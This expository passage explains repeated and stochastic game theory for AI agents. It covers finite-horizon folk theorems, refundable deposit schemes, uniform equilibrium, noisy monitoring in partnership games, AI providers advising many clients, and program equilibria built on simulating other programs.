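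Credible threats become possible when the stage game has several equilibria. In the game of chicken, two agents who yield get 6 each, while an agent that insists against a yielder gets 7 and leaves the other with 2. Suppose the agents yield in every round but the last, where they play the equilibrium in which both randomise (about 4.67 each). If one of them insists before the last round, it must yield in every remaining round while the other insists. An agent that insists in the next-to-last round therefore gains 1 but then gets 2 instead of 4.67, so it loses overall. The threat is credible because the agents play an equilibrium of the stage game in every round after a deviation. If neither deviates, each agent averages 5.87 over ten rounds.

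Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, turn this into a general condition, which they first published in 1985. If each agent has two stage-game equilibria that give it different payoffs, then patient agents in a long finite game can approximate every feasible payoff above the effective minmax. They treat any repeated game as a finite one followed by an "end-game", and the result depends on whether the end-game has enough equilibria to reward or punish each agent.

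They also show that an endless horizon does not by itself guarantee cooperation. In one of their examples, mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 0, and exploiting a cooperator pays x, while the exploited agent gets −3. The continuation probability falls towards 1/2, as slowly as one likes. If x = 4, patient agents can reach any feasible payoff above the minmax. If x = 5, they always defect, even though the game has no last round. Grim play needs a continuation probability of (x − 2)/x, which is 0.5 when x = 4 and 0.6 when x = 5. When x = 5, cooperation must therefore break down once the probability has fallen far enough, and the breakdown unravels back to the first round.

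### Ignoring small gains

Roy Radner proposed a weaker definition of equilibrium, the ε-equilibrium, in which no agent can raise its average payoff by more than ε. If both agents play grim for 100 rounds, the best deviation is to defect in the last round, which adds 2 to the total and 0.02 to the average. Grim play is therefore an ε-equilibrium for ε = 0.02.

A stricter version applies the test to the remaining rounds after every history. With one round left, a gain of 2 is large, so the agents must be allowed to defect near the end. For ε = 0.02, they defect in about the last 100 rounds, a small part of a 10,000-round game.

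Benoît and Krishna point out that a small average gain can be a large total in a long game. A limit on the total gain has the opposite weakness, since a small total may be large compared with what an agent can still earn near the end. They prove a folk theorem that limits both. Even so, cooperation depends on the agents passing up gains they could make by defecting. Once one agent defects in round 100, the other gains 2 by defecting from round 99 on, and the first then gains 2 by defecting from round 98 on. Owners who tune their agents on logs of past interactions may well start this shift toward earlier defection.

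An agent that cannot count the rounds cannot start the unraveling of cooperation from the last round. Sorin notes that tit for tat is an equilibrium of the finite prisoner's dilemma if both agents must use machines with at least two states but fewer states than there are rounds. This result gives little assurance about AI agents with access to a clock or a log, which they could use to count the rounds.

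### Refundable deposits

The deposit scheme of Salizzoni and colleagues keeps exact equilibrium and adds a neutral intermediary. In each round, the agents act, see what everyone did, receive their payoffs, and then decide whether to pay a deposit set in advance. After the last round, each agent gets its deposits back without interest, unless it was the first to deviate, by its action or by withholding a deposit. After any deviation, the agents also switch to the stage-game equilibrium that is worst for the deviator.

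In the running game, three rounds are enough at δ = 0.9. Each agent deposits 0.4 after the first round and 1.6 after the second, and gets 2 back at the end. The table gives the discounted total from each round onward, deposits included.

| Round | Deposit after the round | Comply from here on | Defect now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 7.91 | 6.71 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 5.90 | 5.90 |
| 3 | none | 5.00 | 5.00 |

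In round 3 the refund of 2 exactly offsets the temptation to defect. Salizzoni and colleagues show that the stake must at least equal the temptation in the last round, whatever the discount factor and the horizon, so no smaller stake could work. The agents lose only from the delay in getting their money back, which is worth 0.22 here. Without the deposits, they would defect in every round and get 2.71 in total.

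The general theorem covers any path that the threat of reverting to a stage-game equilibrium would support in the infinite game, with some margin to spare. For every long enough finite horizon, some deposit scheme makes that path a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The proof uses the fact that small deposits can build up a large stake while their present value stays low. At δ = 0.9, deposits of 0.01 in every round total at most 0.1 in present value, yet after 200 rounds the agent has 2 at stake. Well-timed deposits need far fewer rounds, and two or three rounds are enough for most of the prisoner's dilemmas that the paper takes from the literature.

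Benoît and Krishna proposed a precursor to this idea, in which the agents contribute to a fund at the start and divide it at the end. They get nothing from the fund unless they all announce the same division, and this rule creates the many equilibria that the end-game needs. The contributions grow at the market interest rate, whereas the refundable deposits need no interest.

Agents still need to be patient under a deposit scheme. They pay the first deposit only after acting in round 1, so only the value of future cooperation deters them from defecting in that round. In the running game, δ must therefore still exceed 1/2. The intermediary must also see every action and follow the refund rule, which moves the commitment problem from the agents to the intermediary. The smallest deposits that work leave agents exactly indifferent in some rounds, as in the table, so a designer who is unsure of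 the payoffs should ask for larger ones.

### One strategy for every long horizon

All these methods assume that the designer knows the horizon or the discount factor. A *uniform equilibrium* does without this knowledge. Payoffs v are uniform equilibrium payoffs if, for every ε > 0, there are a single set of strategies and a number N such that in every game of n ≥ N rounds

- each agent's average payoff is at least its part of v minus ε, and
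- no agent can get an average above its part of v plus ε by deviating alone.

The same strategies then work for patient agents who discount, because a discounted score is itself a weighted mean of averages over finite horizons. The average over the first n rounds has weight

n(1 − δ)²δ^(n−1)

At δ = 0.999, more than 98% of the weight falls on horizons of at least 200 rounds. Strategies that do well over all long horizons therefore do nearly as well under discounting with δ close to 1.

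Grim play in the prisoner's dilemma passes the test. A deviation adds at most 2 to an agent's total, so it raises the average by at most 2/n, which is 0.01 for n = 200 and less for longer games.

Many equilibria under the limit average or overtaking do not pass this check. Suppose both agents cooperate, but if one defects in round t, the other keeps cooperating until round t² and then defects forever. A defector's long-run average is at most 1, and its running total eventually falls permanently below what cooperating would have earned, so this is a Nash equilibrium under both criteria. In a game of 10,000 rounds, however, an agent that defects from round 100 onward averages 4.98 instead of 3. At δ = 0.999, the same deviation gives a discounted average of about 4.8. For any long horizon and any δ close to 1, there is a round from which defecting brings a large gain.

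*Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (Neyman 2026) connects uniform equilibrium to errors about time preferences. Agents may weight the rounds differently from one another, as long as each agent's weights add up to 1 and never increase over time. If a game has uniform equilibrium payoffs, then for every ε a finite list of strategy profiles covers all such weights. Each profile remains an ε-equilibrium, with nearly the same payoffs, when the designer has slightly misjudged the weights it is meant for.

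This makes uniform equilibrium the safest guarantee when nobody knows how long agents will interact or how patient their owners are. It is still approximate, and an average gain of ε may add up to a large total. A good guarantee therefore also includes a bound on the total an agent could gain by deviating, which is 2 for grim play.

### When actions change the situation

So far the agents have played the same stage game in every round. A *stochastic game* adds a state, such as the stock of a shared resource. The state and the agents' actions determine the payoffs and the probability of each possible next state, so an action can have lasting effects even if no other agent reacts to it.

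The standard example is the Big Match, which Dean Gillette introduced in 1957. Agent 1 can wait or stop, and agent 2 chooses left or right. The table shows agent 1's payoffs, and agent 2 wants to keep them low.

| | Agent 2: left | Agent 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 waits | 0 this round | 1 this round |
| Agent 1 stops | 1 forever | 0 forever |

Agent 2 can hold agent 1 to an average of 1/2 by flipping a coin in every round. Agent 1 has more trouble securing 1/2. If it never stops, agent 2 always plays left and agent 1 gets 0. If it stops with a fixed probability in every round, agent 2 always plays right, and agent 1 locks in 0 when it stops.

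Under discounting, a fixed stopping probability of (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) secures a payoff of exactly 1/2, but only if δ is the true discount factor. An agent that assumes δ = 0.99 uses a stopping probability of about 0.0099. If the true discount factor is 0.9999, an opponent that always plays right limits this agent's payoff to 0.0099.

David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found a strategy in 1968 that needs no δ. In the form that Sorin (1986), in *Asymptotic Properties of a Non-Zero Sum Stochastic Game*, describes, agent 1 stops after n rounds of waiting with probability

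1 / (M + g − n/2)²

where g is its total payoff so far and M is a large number. With M = 10, the probability starts at 1/100. It falls to 1/225 if agent 2 plays right ten times, and rises to 1/25 if agent 2 plays left ten times. Agent 1 is thus more likely to stop when agent 2 has been playing left, which is when stopping tends to pay. The larger M is, the closer the long-run average that agent 1 can secure is to 1/2.

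Mertens and Neyman generalised this in 1981. In every two-agent stochastic game with finitely many states and actions and directly opposed interests, each agent has a strategy that secures nearly the value of the game over all long horizons and for all δ close to 1. Nicolas Vieille proved in 2000 that two agents always have uniform equilibrium payoffs even when their interests are not directly opposed. For three or more agents the question is open, and *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (2025) lists it among the main open problems in game theory. If a mediator sends the agents private recommendations during play, every finite stochastic game with any number of agents has uniform equilibrium payoffs, as Neyman recounts.

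### Where discounted and undiscounted equilibria part ways

Sorin gives agent 2 its own interests in the Big Match. Agent 1's payoffs are as before.

| | Agent 2: left | Agent 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 waits | 0, 1 this round | 1, 0 this round |
| Agent 1 stops | 1, 0 forever | 0, 2 forever |

The minmax payoffs are 1/2 and 2/3, and this pair is also the only equilibrium payoff for every δ below 1 and every finite number of rounds. Without discounting, the equilibrium payoffs are the pairs (a, 2(1 − a)) for every a between 1/2 and 2/3, such as (0.6, 0.8). In ordinary repeated games, the undiscounted set may include payoffs that discounted equilibria don't yield, but it never omits any that they do, whereas here it omits the only pair they yield.

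The cause is the time before agent 1 stops. While it waits, the agents share only 1 per round, and after it stops with agent 2 playing right, they share 2. In the discounted equilibrium, agent 2 plays left half the time, and agent 1 stops with probability (1 − δ)/(3 − δ) in each round. If agent 1 stopped with a higher probability, agent 2 would switch to right to lock in 2. When the agents are more patient, agent 1 takes longer to stop, but each round carries less weight, so two thirds of the discounted weight always falls on rounds of waiting. Under the limit average, a finite wait does not affect the payoff.

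The undiscounted payoffs are still relevant to patient agents because they are uniform equilibrium payoffs. When δ is close to 1, some strategies yield about 0.6 and 0.8, and no agent can gain more than a small ε by deviating from them. Exact equilibria at these values of δ yield only 1/2 and 2/3, so both agents can do better by ignoring small gains than by exploiting every small advantage.

### Folk theorems with a changing state

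Stopping in Sorin's game is irreversible, and the folk theorems for stochastic games exclude cases in which the current state matters forever. *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* (Dutta, 1995) covers ordinary repeated games as a special case. *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009) assumes that no single agent can stop the game from moving among all its states. The other agents can then ensure that today's state has little effect on the distant future, so a deviator cannot escape punishment by steering the game into a favourable state and keeping it there.

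Vieille, Hörner and colleagues (2011), in *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games*, use the broader condition that the equilibrium payoffs of very patient agents do not depend on the initial state. If the next state and any public signal also reveal enough about the agents' actions, every feasible payoff above the minmax is an equilibrium payoff for δ close enough to 1. The state can thus help expose a deviation, for example when a shared stock shrinks faster than it should.

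A long finite horizon again requires an extra condition. *A Folk theorem for stochastic games with finite horizon* (Marlats, 2015) adds one similar to Benoît and Krishna's. Some equilibrium payoffs must be the same from every state in the limit, and each agent must have other equilibrium payoffs that leave it worse off.

Moving more often raises an agent's δ, but it does not make the state change sooner if the state changes at a rate fixed in real time. Suppose a state lasts an hour on average and agents discount payoffs at a rate of 1 per hour. The current state then accounts for half of the total weight an agent puts on the future, whether the agent moves every minute or every millisecond. Theorems that rely on the initial state's effect on payoffs vanishing therefore do not apply to fast-moving agents. *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes* (Pęski and Wiseman,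 2015) proves a theorem that does apply, with feasible and individually rational payoffs redefined for this setting.

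## Allowing for noisy observation of what other agents did

The results so far assume that every agent sees exactly what the others did, but in practice an agent may see only the result. For example, two agents that share a task may learn that it failed without knowing whether the cause was one agent's lack of effort or bad luck. Game theorists call this imperfect monitoring, and the payoff criteria differ more sharply under it than in any case above. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that two agents who observe each other perfectly can approach any efficient payoff above the minmax as δ approaches 1. When the agents see only noisy results, part of the gain from cooperation can be unattainable at every δ below 1.

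### The partnership game

The standard example comes from Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986), in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*. Two partners choose efforts a₁ and a₂. Their project succeeds with probability a₁ + a₂ (or for certain, if the sum exceeds 1), and a success pays each partner 1. Effort costs partner i an amount q·aᵢ², so its expected payoff is

a₁ + a₂ − q·aᵢ²

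The partners see whether the project succeeded but not each other's effort. For q = 2.8 the main cases are:

| | Effort of each | Chance of success | Payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot equilibrium | 0.179 | 36% | 0.268 |
| Best equal outcome | 0.357 | 71% | 0.357 |
| Best equilibrium with discounting | 0.500 | 100% | 0.300 |

In the one-shot equilibrium, each partner ignores how its effort benefits the other, so it puts in half the effort that would be best for both.

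The last row is surprising. Radner and colleagues prove that the partners' average payoff cannot exceed 0.3 in any equilibrium, for any δ below 1. They write out the proof for strategies that do not randomise and omit the longer argument for the rest. Dividing payoffs unequally cannot make an equilibrium efficient either, because every efficient pair of non-negative payoffs averages at least 0.301.

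The partners reach 0.3 by each putting in an effort of 1/2 until the first failure and the one-shot effort from then on. This is an equilibrium if δ is at least 56/57, or about 0.982, and a higher δ gains them nothing. They work harder than is efficient because doing so makes failure impossible as long as both comply. A failure then proves that someone shirked, so the punishment never starts by accident.

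### What bad luck costs

Suppose the partners aim for the efficient effort of 0.357 instead. A partner that cuts its effort by a small amount x saves about 2x in effort costs and loses x in expected revenue, for a net gain of about x. The cut also makes failure more likely by x. To deter it, each failure must lead to a punishment that takes away the equivalent of 1 in this round's payoff. But the project fails in 28.6% of rounds even when both partners work as agreed, so the punishments lower each partner's payoff by an average of 0.286 per round. That leaves each with 0.071, far less than they would get without punishments.

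Patience does not reduce this cost. A more patient partner needs a smaller drop in its future per-round payoff to be deterred, but it also gives that drop more weight, and the two effects cancel exactly. For any common effort a between the one-shot level and 1/2, the best payoff the partners can hope for is

1 − 2qa + 3qa²

and δ does not appear in it. The expression is highest at one of the two ends of the range, where the partners either need no punishment or never trigger one by accident.

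Both partners have to lose future payoff after a failure. They can't be rewarded for success instead, because the reward would have to lift their future payoff above the best equilibrium payoff, which is impossible by definition. Nor can value be taken from one partner after a failure and given to the other, because the partner who gained would profit from failures and shirk.

The difficulty disappears if only one agent's actions are hidden. Changes in the other agent's payoff can then offset the hidden agent's rewards and punishments, since noisy results aren't needed to enforce the other agent's cooperation. Radner's *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (1985) shows that an employer and a worker can get as close as they like to efficient play if both are patient enough.

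The prisoner's dilemma has the same problem when the agents share a single noisy signal. Kobayashi, Ohta and Sekiguchi (2008), in *Optimal Sharing Rules in Repeated Partnerships*, derive the loss for two partners who may differ, extending a formula for identical agents from *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991):

best payoff = cooperative payoff − (gain from defecting) / (L − 1)

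Here L is the number of times more likely the bad signal becomes when one agent defects. Suppose the agents in the running game see neither actions nor payoffs, only a shared alarm. It sounds with probability 0.1 if both cooperate and 0.6 if one of them defects. Then L = 6, and the best payoff from joint cooperation without randomising is 3 − 2/5 = 2.6. The agents can reach it by switching to permanent defection with some probability after each alarm:

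| δ | Chance of permanent defection after an alarm | Payoff of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 28% | 2.6 |
| 0.99 | 2.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.999 | 0.25% | 2.6 |

More patient agents can forgive more alarms, but a breakdown costs them correspondingly more.

Kobayashi and colleagues also let the partners agree in advance on how to split the revenue. If the partners are impatient or the project is not productive enough, the best rule gives all of it to the more productive partner, who then works alone, which makes punishments unnecessary.

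### Why long reviews are free without discounting

Radner (1986) proves in *Repeated Partnership Games with Imperfect Monitoring and No Discounting* that partners who see only outcomes can still sustain efficient effort under the limit average. They can do so with what Radner calls *review strategies*, in which they judge long records instead of single outcomes.

Suppose the partners in the example work efficiently for 10,000 rounds and then count their successes. They expect 7,143, with a standard deviation of about 45. If they count fewer than 6,943, they put in only the one-shot effort for the next 10,000 rounds. Otherwise they start a new review immediately.

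- Honest partners fail a review about once in 200,000 times.
- A partner that puts in only the one-shot effort throughout gains 893 in total. It also lowers the expected number of successes by 1,786, so it almost certainly fails and loses the 893 again during the punishment.
- A partner that shirks only slightly can pass. But each unit it gains costs at least one expected success, so it can gain only a little over 200, or about 0.02 per round.

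Longer reviews are more accurate because luck averages out. The standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the partners can tolerate a smaller shortfall per round and still raise fewer false alarms. Under the limit average, they can make each review longer than the last. False alarms and undetected shirking then don't affect the long-run average, even though the early, short reviews are less accurate, and each partner averages the full 0.357.

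Partners who discount can use the same 10,000-round review, and if δ is close enough to 1, neither can gain much more than 0.02 per round by deviating. The plan is therefore an approximate equilibrium, but not an exact one, because a partner that follows the count will at some point see that the review is sure to pass or sure to fail, and will then stop working. An exact equilibrium has to give both partners a reason to work in every round, which means some payoff is again lost to bad luck.

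### Signals that identify the deviator

A failed project does not show which partner reduced effort. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, trace the inefficiency to the small number of outcomes. The partners can choose among many effort levels but see only success or failure, so they cannot tell many pairs of effort levels apart. For example, a 0.1 cut in effort has the same effect on the chance of success whichever partner makes it.

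Better signals remove the inefficiency even under discounting. The central condition of Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin's *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (1994) is that at some combinations of actions, no deviation by one agent produces the same distribution of public outcomes as a deviation by another. According to *fudenberg levine and maskin* (2010), a blog summary of the theorem, almost all games meet the requirements for the version in which agents threaten to return to a stage-game equilibrium, if the number of public outcomes is at least the combined number of actions of any two agents. The version with minmax threats also requires the outcomes to distinguish each agent's own actions from one another, whatever the other agents do.

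In the running game, replacing the shared alarm with a separate one for each agent is enough. Each alarm sounds with probability 0.1 if its agent cooperates and 0.6 if its agent defects. The two alarms have four possible joint outcomes, for two agents with two actions each. When an alarm sounds, its agent must still lose the equivalent of 4 in this round's payoff, because defecting gains 2 and raises the chance of an alarm by 0.5. But the other agent can now gain what that agent loses.

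If the agents keep an account, an alarm against agent 1 moves value from agent 1 to agent 2, and an alarm against agent 2 moves it back. False alarms occur equally often against both, so most of these transfers cancel. One agent needs to exploit the other only in the rounds that settle the remaining balance, which grows much more slowly than the number of rounds. Patient agents can therefore get close to 3 each, but convergence is slow. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) reports that, for public signals, the distance to efficient payoffs shrinks with the square root of 1 − δ, so halving it takes agents who are about four times as patient.

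The agents must also be willing to treat each other unequally. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that models of price-fixing cartels produce inefficient outcomes because they cover only symmetric equilibria, in which the firms cannot single out a deviator. Two agents designed to respond identically to every public signal would have the same problem, however good the signals are.

Some plans have agents occasionally defect at random, because this can make the signals more revealing and may benefit both agents overall. But, as with punishers who randomise, their later rewards must be tuned to δ to keep them indifferent between cooperating and defecting. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) finds that not knowing δ precisely severely limits randomisation. In its noisy prisoner's dilemma, when the signals are private and independent across agents, the only equilibrium left is permanent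 defection, even if the agents know that δ is close to 1.

### Why faster play need not help

Moving more often raises δ, but under noise each shorter round yields less evidence. Pearce and colleagues therefore distinguish three changes that are equivalent when agents see everything: a lower interest rate, shorter rounds, and quicker reports of what happened. Under noise, a lower interest rate always helps cooperation, but shorter rounds and quicker reports harm it when the rate is already low.

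The formula with L shows how this can happen. Suppose the shared alarm in the running game is a one-minute round without a success. This happens 10% of the time if both agents cooperate and 60% of the time if one defects, so the best payoff is 2.6 as before. If the agents instead move every second, while successes arrive at the same rates per minute, a round passes without a success 96.2% of the time under cooperation and 99.2% of the time after a defection. L falls to 1.03 and the loss in the formula rises to 66, far more than cooperation is worth. With these success rates, joint cooperation of this kind fails at every δ once rounds are shorter than about 23 seconds.

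The result is different if the signal is an accident rather than a missing success, because a single accident is strong evidence of defection however short the round is. If accidents occur in 10% of cooperative minutes and 60% of minutes with a defection, shortening rounds from one minute to one second raises L from 6 to about 8.6 and the best payoff to 2.74.

When the evidence is a missing success, delaying reports can restore cooperation. If agents still move every second but learn only at the end of each minute whether there was any success, they can each get about 1.9 by punishing only minutes without one. With reports every five minutes, they can each get about 2.8 by punishing only periods without a success. The five-minute scheme takes extreme patience, because honest agents trigger the punishment in only one report out of 100,000, and it must be severe enough to matter despite being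 so rare. A delayed report works like a review whose running count nobody can see, so no agent learns midway that its effort has stopped mattering.

Sugaya and Wolitzky give a general limit on what noisy evidence can support. In any equilibrium,

gain from a deviation ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance )

The agent's gain from deviating and the variance of its per-round payoff are both averages over equilibrium play. Detectability measures how much the deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. It is the average squared change, where each signal's change is a fraction of its normal probability and the average is weighted by those normal probabilities. The limit arises because an agent is deterred only if its future payoff varies with the signals and the signals vary with its action. The limit holds for public and private signals, and even if a neutral mediator collects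 all the signals and privately tells each agent what to do.

Sugaya and Wolitzky apply it to a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection 0, a lone defector 2 and its victim −1. Each agent's action produces its own signal, which is correct with probability π. The agents' average payoff in equilibrium is then at most

1 − (1/5) × (1 − δ)/δ × π(1 − π)/(2π − 1)²

as long as this is at least 1/2. Suppose payoffs lose value at a rate of 1 per hour and evidence accumulates steadily over time:

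| Time between moves | Signal correct | 1 − δ | Detectability of defecting | Payoff at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 53% | 0.017 | 0.014 | 0.77 |
| 1 second | 50.4% | 0.00028 | 0.00024 | 0.77 |
| 1 millisecond | 50.01% | 0.00000028 | 0.00000024 | 0.77 |

Moving 60,000 times as often does not change the limit, because detectability shrinks as fast as 1 − δ. If the one-second signals were still correct 53% of the time, the limit would rise to 0.996. An operator of fast agents therefore gains more from better logs than from faster moves.

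A near converse holds when each agent's action produces its own independent public signal. If detectability is large enough relative to 1 − δ and no signal is too rare, the agents can reach almost every payoff that improves on the equilibria of the stage game. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) shows that cooperation in large groups is impossible if the information per agent is much smaller than the discount rate.

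### AI systems that advise many clients

*Who Is Really Playing?* studies another form of imperfect monitoring, in which a few AI providers each advise a large population of clients. In every round, the clients meet at random and play a base game, such as the prisoner's dilemma, as their provider instructs. Everyone knows each provider's share of the clients in each role. A provider's payoff is the discounted total of its clients' payoffs. Each provider sees what happened in its clients' games, but not who advised the other players.

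Shared advice can change behavior even in a single round, but only if some provider advises clients in more than one role. Suppose provider A advises 90% of the clients in each role of the running game and provider B advises the rest. A's clients mostly meet one another, so A does best by having them cooperate, which yields 2.7 per client. B has its clients defect and gets 4.6 per client. To make B cooperate as well, A needs the game to be repeated so that it can threaten to retaliate if B's clients defect.

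A knows whom to punish when there are only two providers, but may not when there are three or more. The paper illustrates this *attribution problem* with a heist. A planner, a burglar and a driver each name one of the other two to investigators. If two of them name the same person, that person loses 2.1 and the accusers gain 1 each. They agree to blame one another in a circle (planner to burglar, burglar to driver, driver back to planner), so that investigators convict nobody and everyone gets 0. Each of three providers advises 80% of the clients in one role and 10% of the clients in each other role. Now suppose 1% of the burglars name the planner instead of the driver. The population is too large for this to be chance, but any of the three providers could have told them to do it.

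The strategies in the proof solve the problem by reviewing one provider at a time:

1. All providers follow a fixed cycle of instructions that yields the target payoffs, in long blocks of rounds.
2. In random rounds that nobody else can predict, the provider under review makes a *test move*. It tells all its clients in each role to take the same randomly chosen action.
3. If some action ever becomes more common than the provider under review could have made it alone, someone else must have deviated. The others clear this provider and review the next one.
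4. If that does not happen but too many rounds in the block depart from the cycle, the others hold the provider under review to its minmax payoff for a fixed time. Then they review it again.

In the heist, suppose the planners' provider is under review and a test move has its burglars, who are 10% of all burglars, name the planner. If another provider has secretly had 1% of all burglars do the same, the total is 11%, which is more than the planners' provider could have produced alone. A deviator cannot time its deviations to avoid the tests, so if it deviates often, some of its deviations will coincide with tests. Once the deviator is under review, the others never clear it, because they are all complying and the total never exceeds what the deviator could have produced alone.

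False alarms are rare if the blocks are long. Suppose the provider makes test moves in 1% of rounds and the others punish it if more than 3% of the rounds in a block depart from the cycle. In a block of 50,000 rounds, an honest provider causes about 500 departures, and its risk of punishment is below 1 in 20,000 by the bound in the proof.

The result is still only an approximate Nash equilibrium. In this example, the provider under review can deviate profitably in up to 3% of rounds without being punished. It can also skip test moves that would lower its payoff. A provider that is not yet under review can gain from deviating until its turn comes, and honest providers are occasionally punished by mistake. Rarer tests, longer blocks and a δ closer to 1 reduce all of these effects, but no fixed plan eliminates any of them. In the theorem, the permitted gain ε is therefore fixed first, and the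 plan and then the patience required of the providers depend on it. The theorem does not show that providers would be willing to carry out the punishments. The paper does not treat the limit average, under which ever longer blocks would presumably remove the remaining gains, as they do in the partnership game.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin's theorem does not cover this setting because it assumes finitely many actions, while a provider can divide its clients among instructions in infinitely many ways. Marie Laclau and Tristan Tomala proved in 2017 that exact equilibria exist in games with infinitely many actions and exact public observation, but for a smaller set of payoffs.

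The clearing rule also requires the providers to know the market shares accurately. If the planners' provider advised 12% of the burglars while the others believed it advised 10%, it could clear itself by deviating on a large scale. The paper extends the theorem to shares that vary at random over time, but the providers must still know the distribution in each round.

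## Committing by announced strategy or readable program

In the earlier sections, agents could always change their minds, so a threat could deter only if the agent making it would find it worth carrying out. An agent that can bind itself in advance can deter others even with threats that would lower its own payoff if carried out, provided that the others know about them. An owner can make a commitment known by publishing the agent's program or announcing its strategy. Agents can also infer a commitment from past behaviour, which is a matter of reputation. Some commitments depend heavily on the payoff criterion, while others work in a single encounter and need no criterion.

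### Programs that read one another

In a program game, each owner submits a program that receives the source code of the other programs and then chooses an action. The programs play the stage game once, so there is no stream of payoffs to score. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs in which no owner gains by submitting a different program.

Suppose both owners in the running prisoner's dilemma submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both agents then cooperate and get 3. An owner who submits any other program faces a defector and gets at most 1, so cooperation is an equilibrium no matter how impatient the owners are.

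The general theorem, which Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 2004, is that a program equilibrium can yield any individually rational payoffs that the agents can reach by randomising independently (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, 2024). Punishments do not have to be credible. In the game with the extra action X, for example, agent 1 can cooperate one time in five while agent 2 always cooperates, for payoffs of 4.6 and 0.6. Each program plays X if it meets an unexpected program, which holds that program's owner to 0. Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a similar theorem in 2010 for two agents who can each make a commitment that depends on the other's, or decline to commit.

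These equilibria are fragile because the programs compare text. If two owners write the same rule with different variable names, their programs defect against each other. A more robust program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate with each other, but Cooper and colleagues point out that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible.

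### Programs that run one another

A program can also run its opponent to find out what it does. If both programs do this, each run starts another and neither ever finishes. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld solved this with a program that cooperates outright with probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program plays against it and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright, and every program in the chain copies its move.

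A constant defector gets 5 when the program cooperates outright and 1 otherwise:

defector's payoff = 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε

This is at most 3 if ε ≤ 1/2. With δ = 1 − ε, it is exactly the score of 5 − 4δ that a defector gets against a grim partner, so the condition mirrors the grim threshold of δ ≥ 1/2. A small ε deters better but takes more computation:

| ε | Constant defector gets | Average number of program runs in a chain |
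|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3.00 | 2 |
| 1/3 | 2.33 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 1.40 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 100 |

A value of ε that deters constant defection does not always deter partial defection. At ε = 1/2, a program that defects half the time gets 3.125, because its partner still cooperates three quarters of the time. In general, a program that defects with a small probability q gains about 2q from its own defections and loses about 3(1 − ε)q from its partner's. Deterring every such program therefore requires ε ≤ 1/3. The corresponding condition in the repeated game is δ ≥ 2/3, the patience needed when a player who defects gains 2 now and loses 3 one round later.

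With three agents, the method may never finish. If each program simulates both others with probability 1 − ε, new simulations start faster than old ones end. At ε = 0.1, the probability that they all finish is only 1/9.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all programs access to the same sequence of random numbers:

1. A program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. This count, T, is the number of earlier rounds it will look at.
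2. If T is 0, the program makes its opening move.
3. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on shortened versions of the sequence, so that they look at 0, 1, …, T − 1 earlier rounds.
4. It then applies a policy, such as grim play, to the resulting history.

A program cannot distinguish a real run from a simulation inside another program, just as an agent in a repeated game does not know whether the current round is the last. The expected payoffs in the single real encounter equal the discounted scores of the repeated game with δ = 1 − ε. A program equilibrium can therefore achieve any feasible payoffs strictly above the minmax if ε is small enough. In the running game, programs with a grim policy deter every deviation if ε ≤ 1/2. The limit average has no counterpart, because programs with ε = 0 would simulate one another forever.

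The programs repeat many of the same simulations, so for small ε their expected running time is infinite unless they store results. With storage, it is finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε. Owners can produce the shared random numbers themselves. Each includes a random seed in its program, and the programs combine the seeds, so an owner cannot influence the result as long as the others choose theirs at random. Finite seeds allow only finitely many sequences, so there is a largest possible T. A program that detected this T could safely defect, because its run would have to be real. Longer seeds make this case rarer and harder to find.

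### Without shared randomness

If each program draws its own random numbers, the correspondence with repeated games no longer holds. Cooper and colleagues show this with a game of trust. Agent 1 can keep 3 or send it to agent 2, in which case it doubles to 6. Agent 2 can then return 4 or keep everything.

In the repeated game, agent 1 can threaten to stop sending money. Agent 2 gets 2 per round if it is fair, or 6 once if it is greedy, so it stays fair if δ ≥ 2/3. In the program game, agent 2's program can be greedy with a small probability q, using one random number per run to decide for the real encounter and all the simulated rounds. However many rounds agent 1's program checks, it finds greed with a probability of at most q, regardless of what agent 2 does in the real encounter. Agent 2 gains 4q from greed and loses about 2q because agent 1 sometimes keeps the money, so this is profitable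 for every value of ε.

A different pair of programs does work. Agent 2's program is simply fair and simulates nothing. Agent 1's program runs it twice with independent random numbers, and sends the money only if it was fair both times. If agent 2 is greedy with probability q, its expected payoff is

(1 − q)² × (2 + 4q) = 2 − 6q² + 4q³

which is never more than 2. With only one test run it could get 2.25 by being greedy a quarter of the time.

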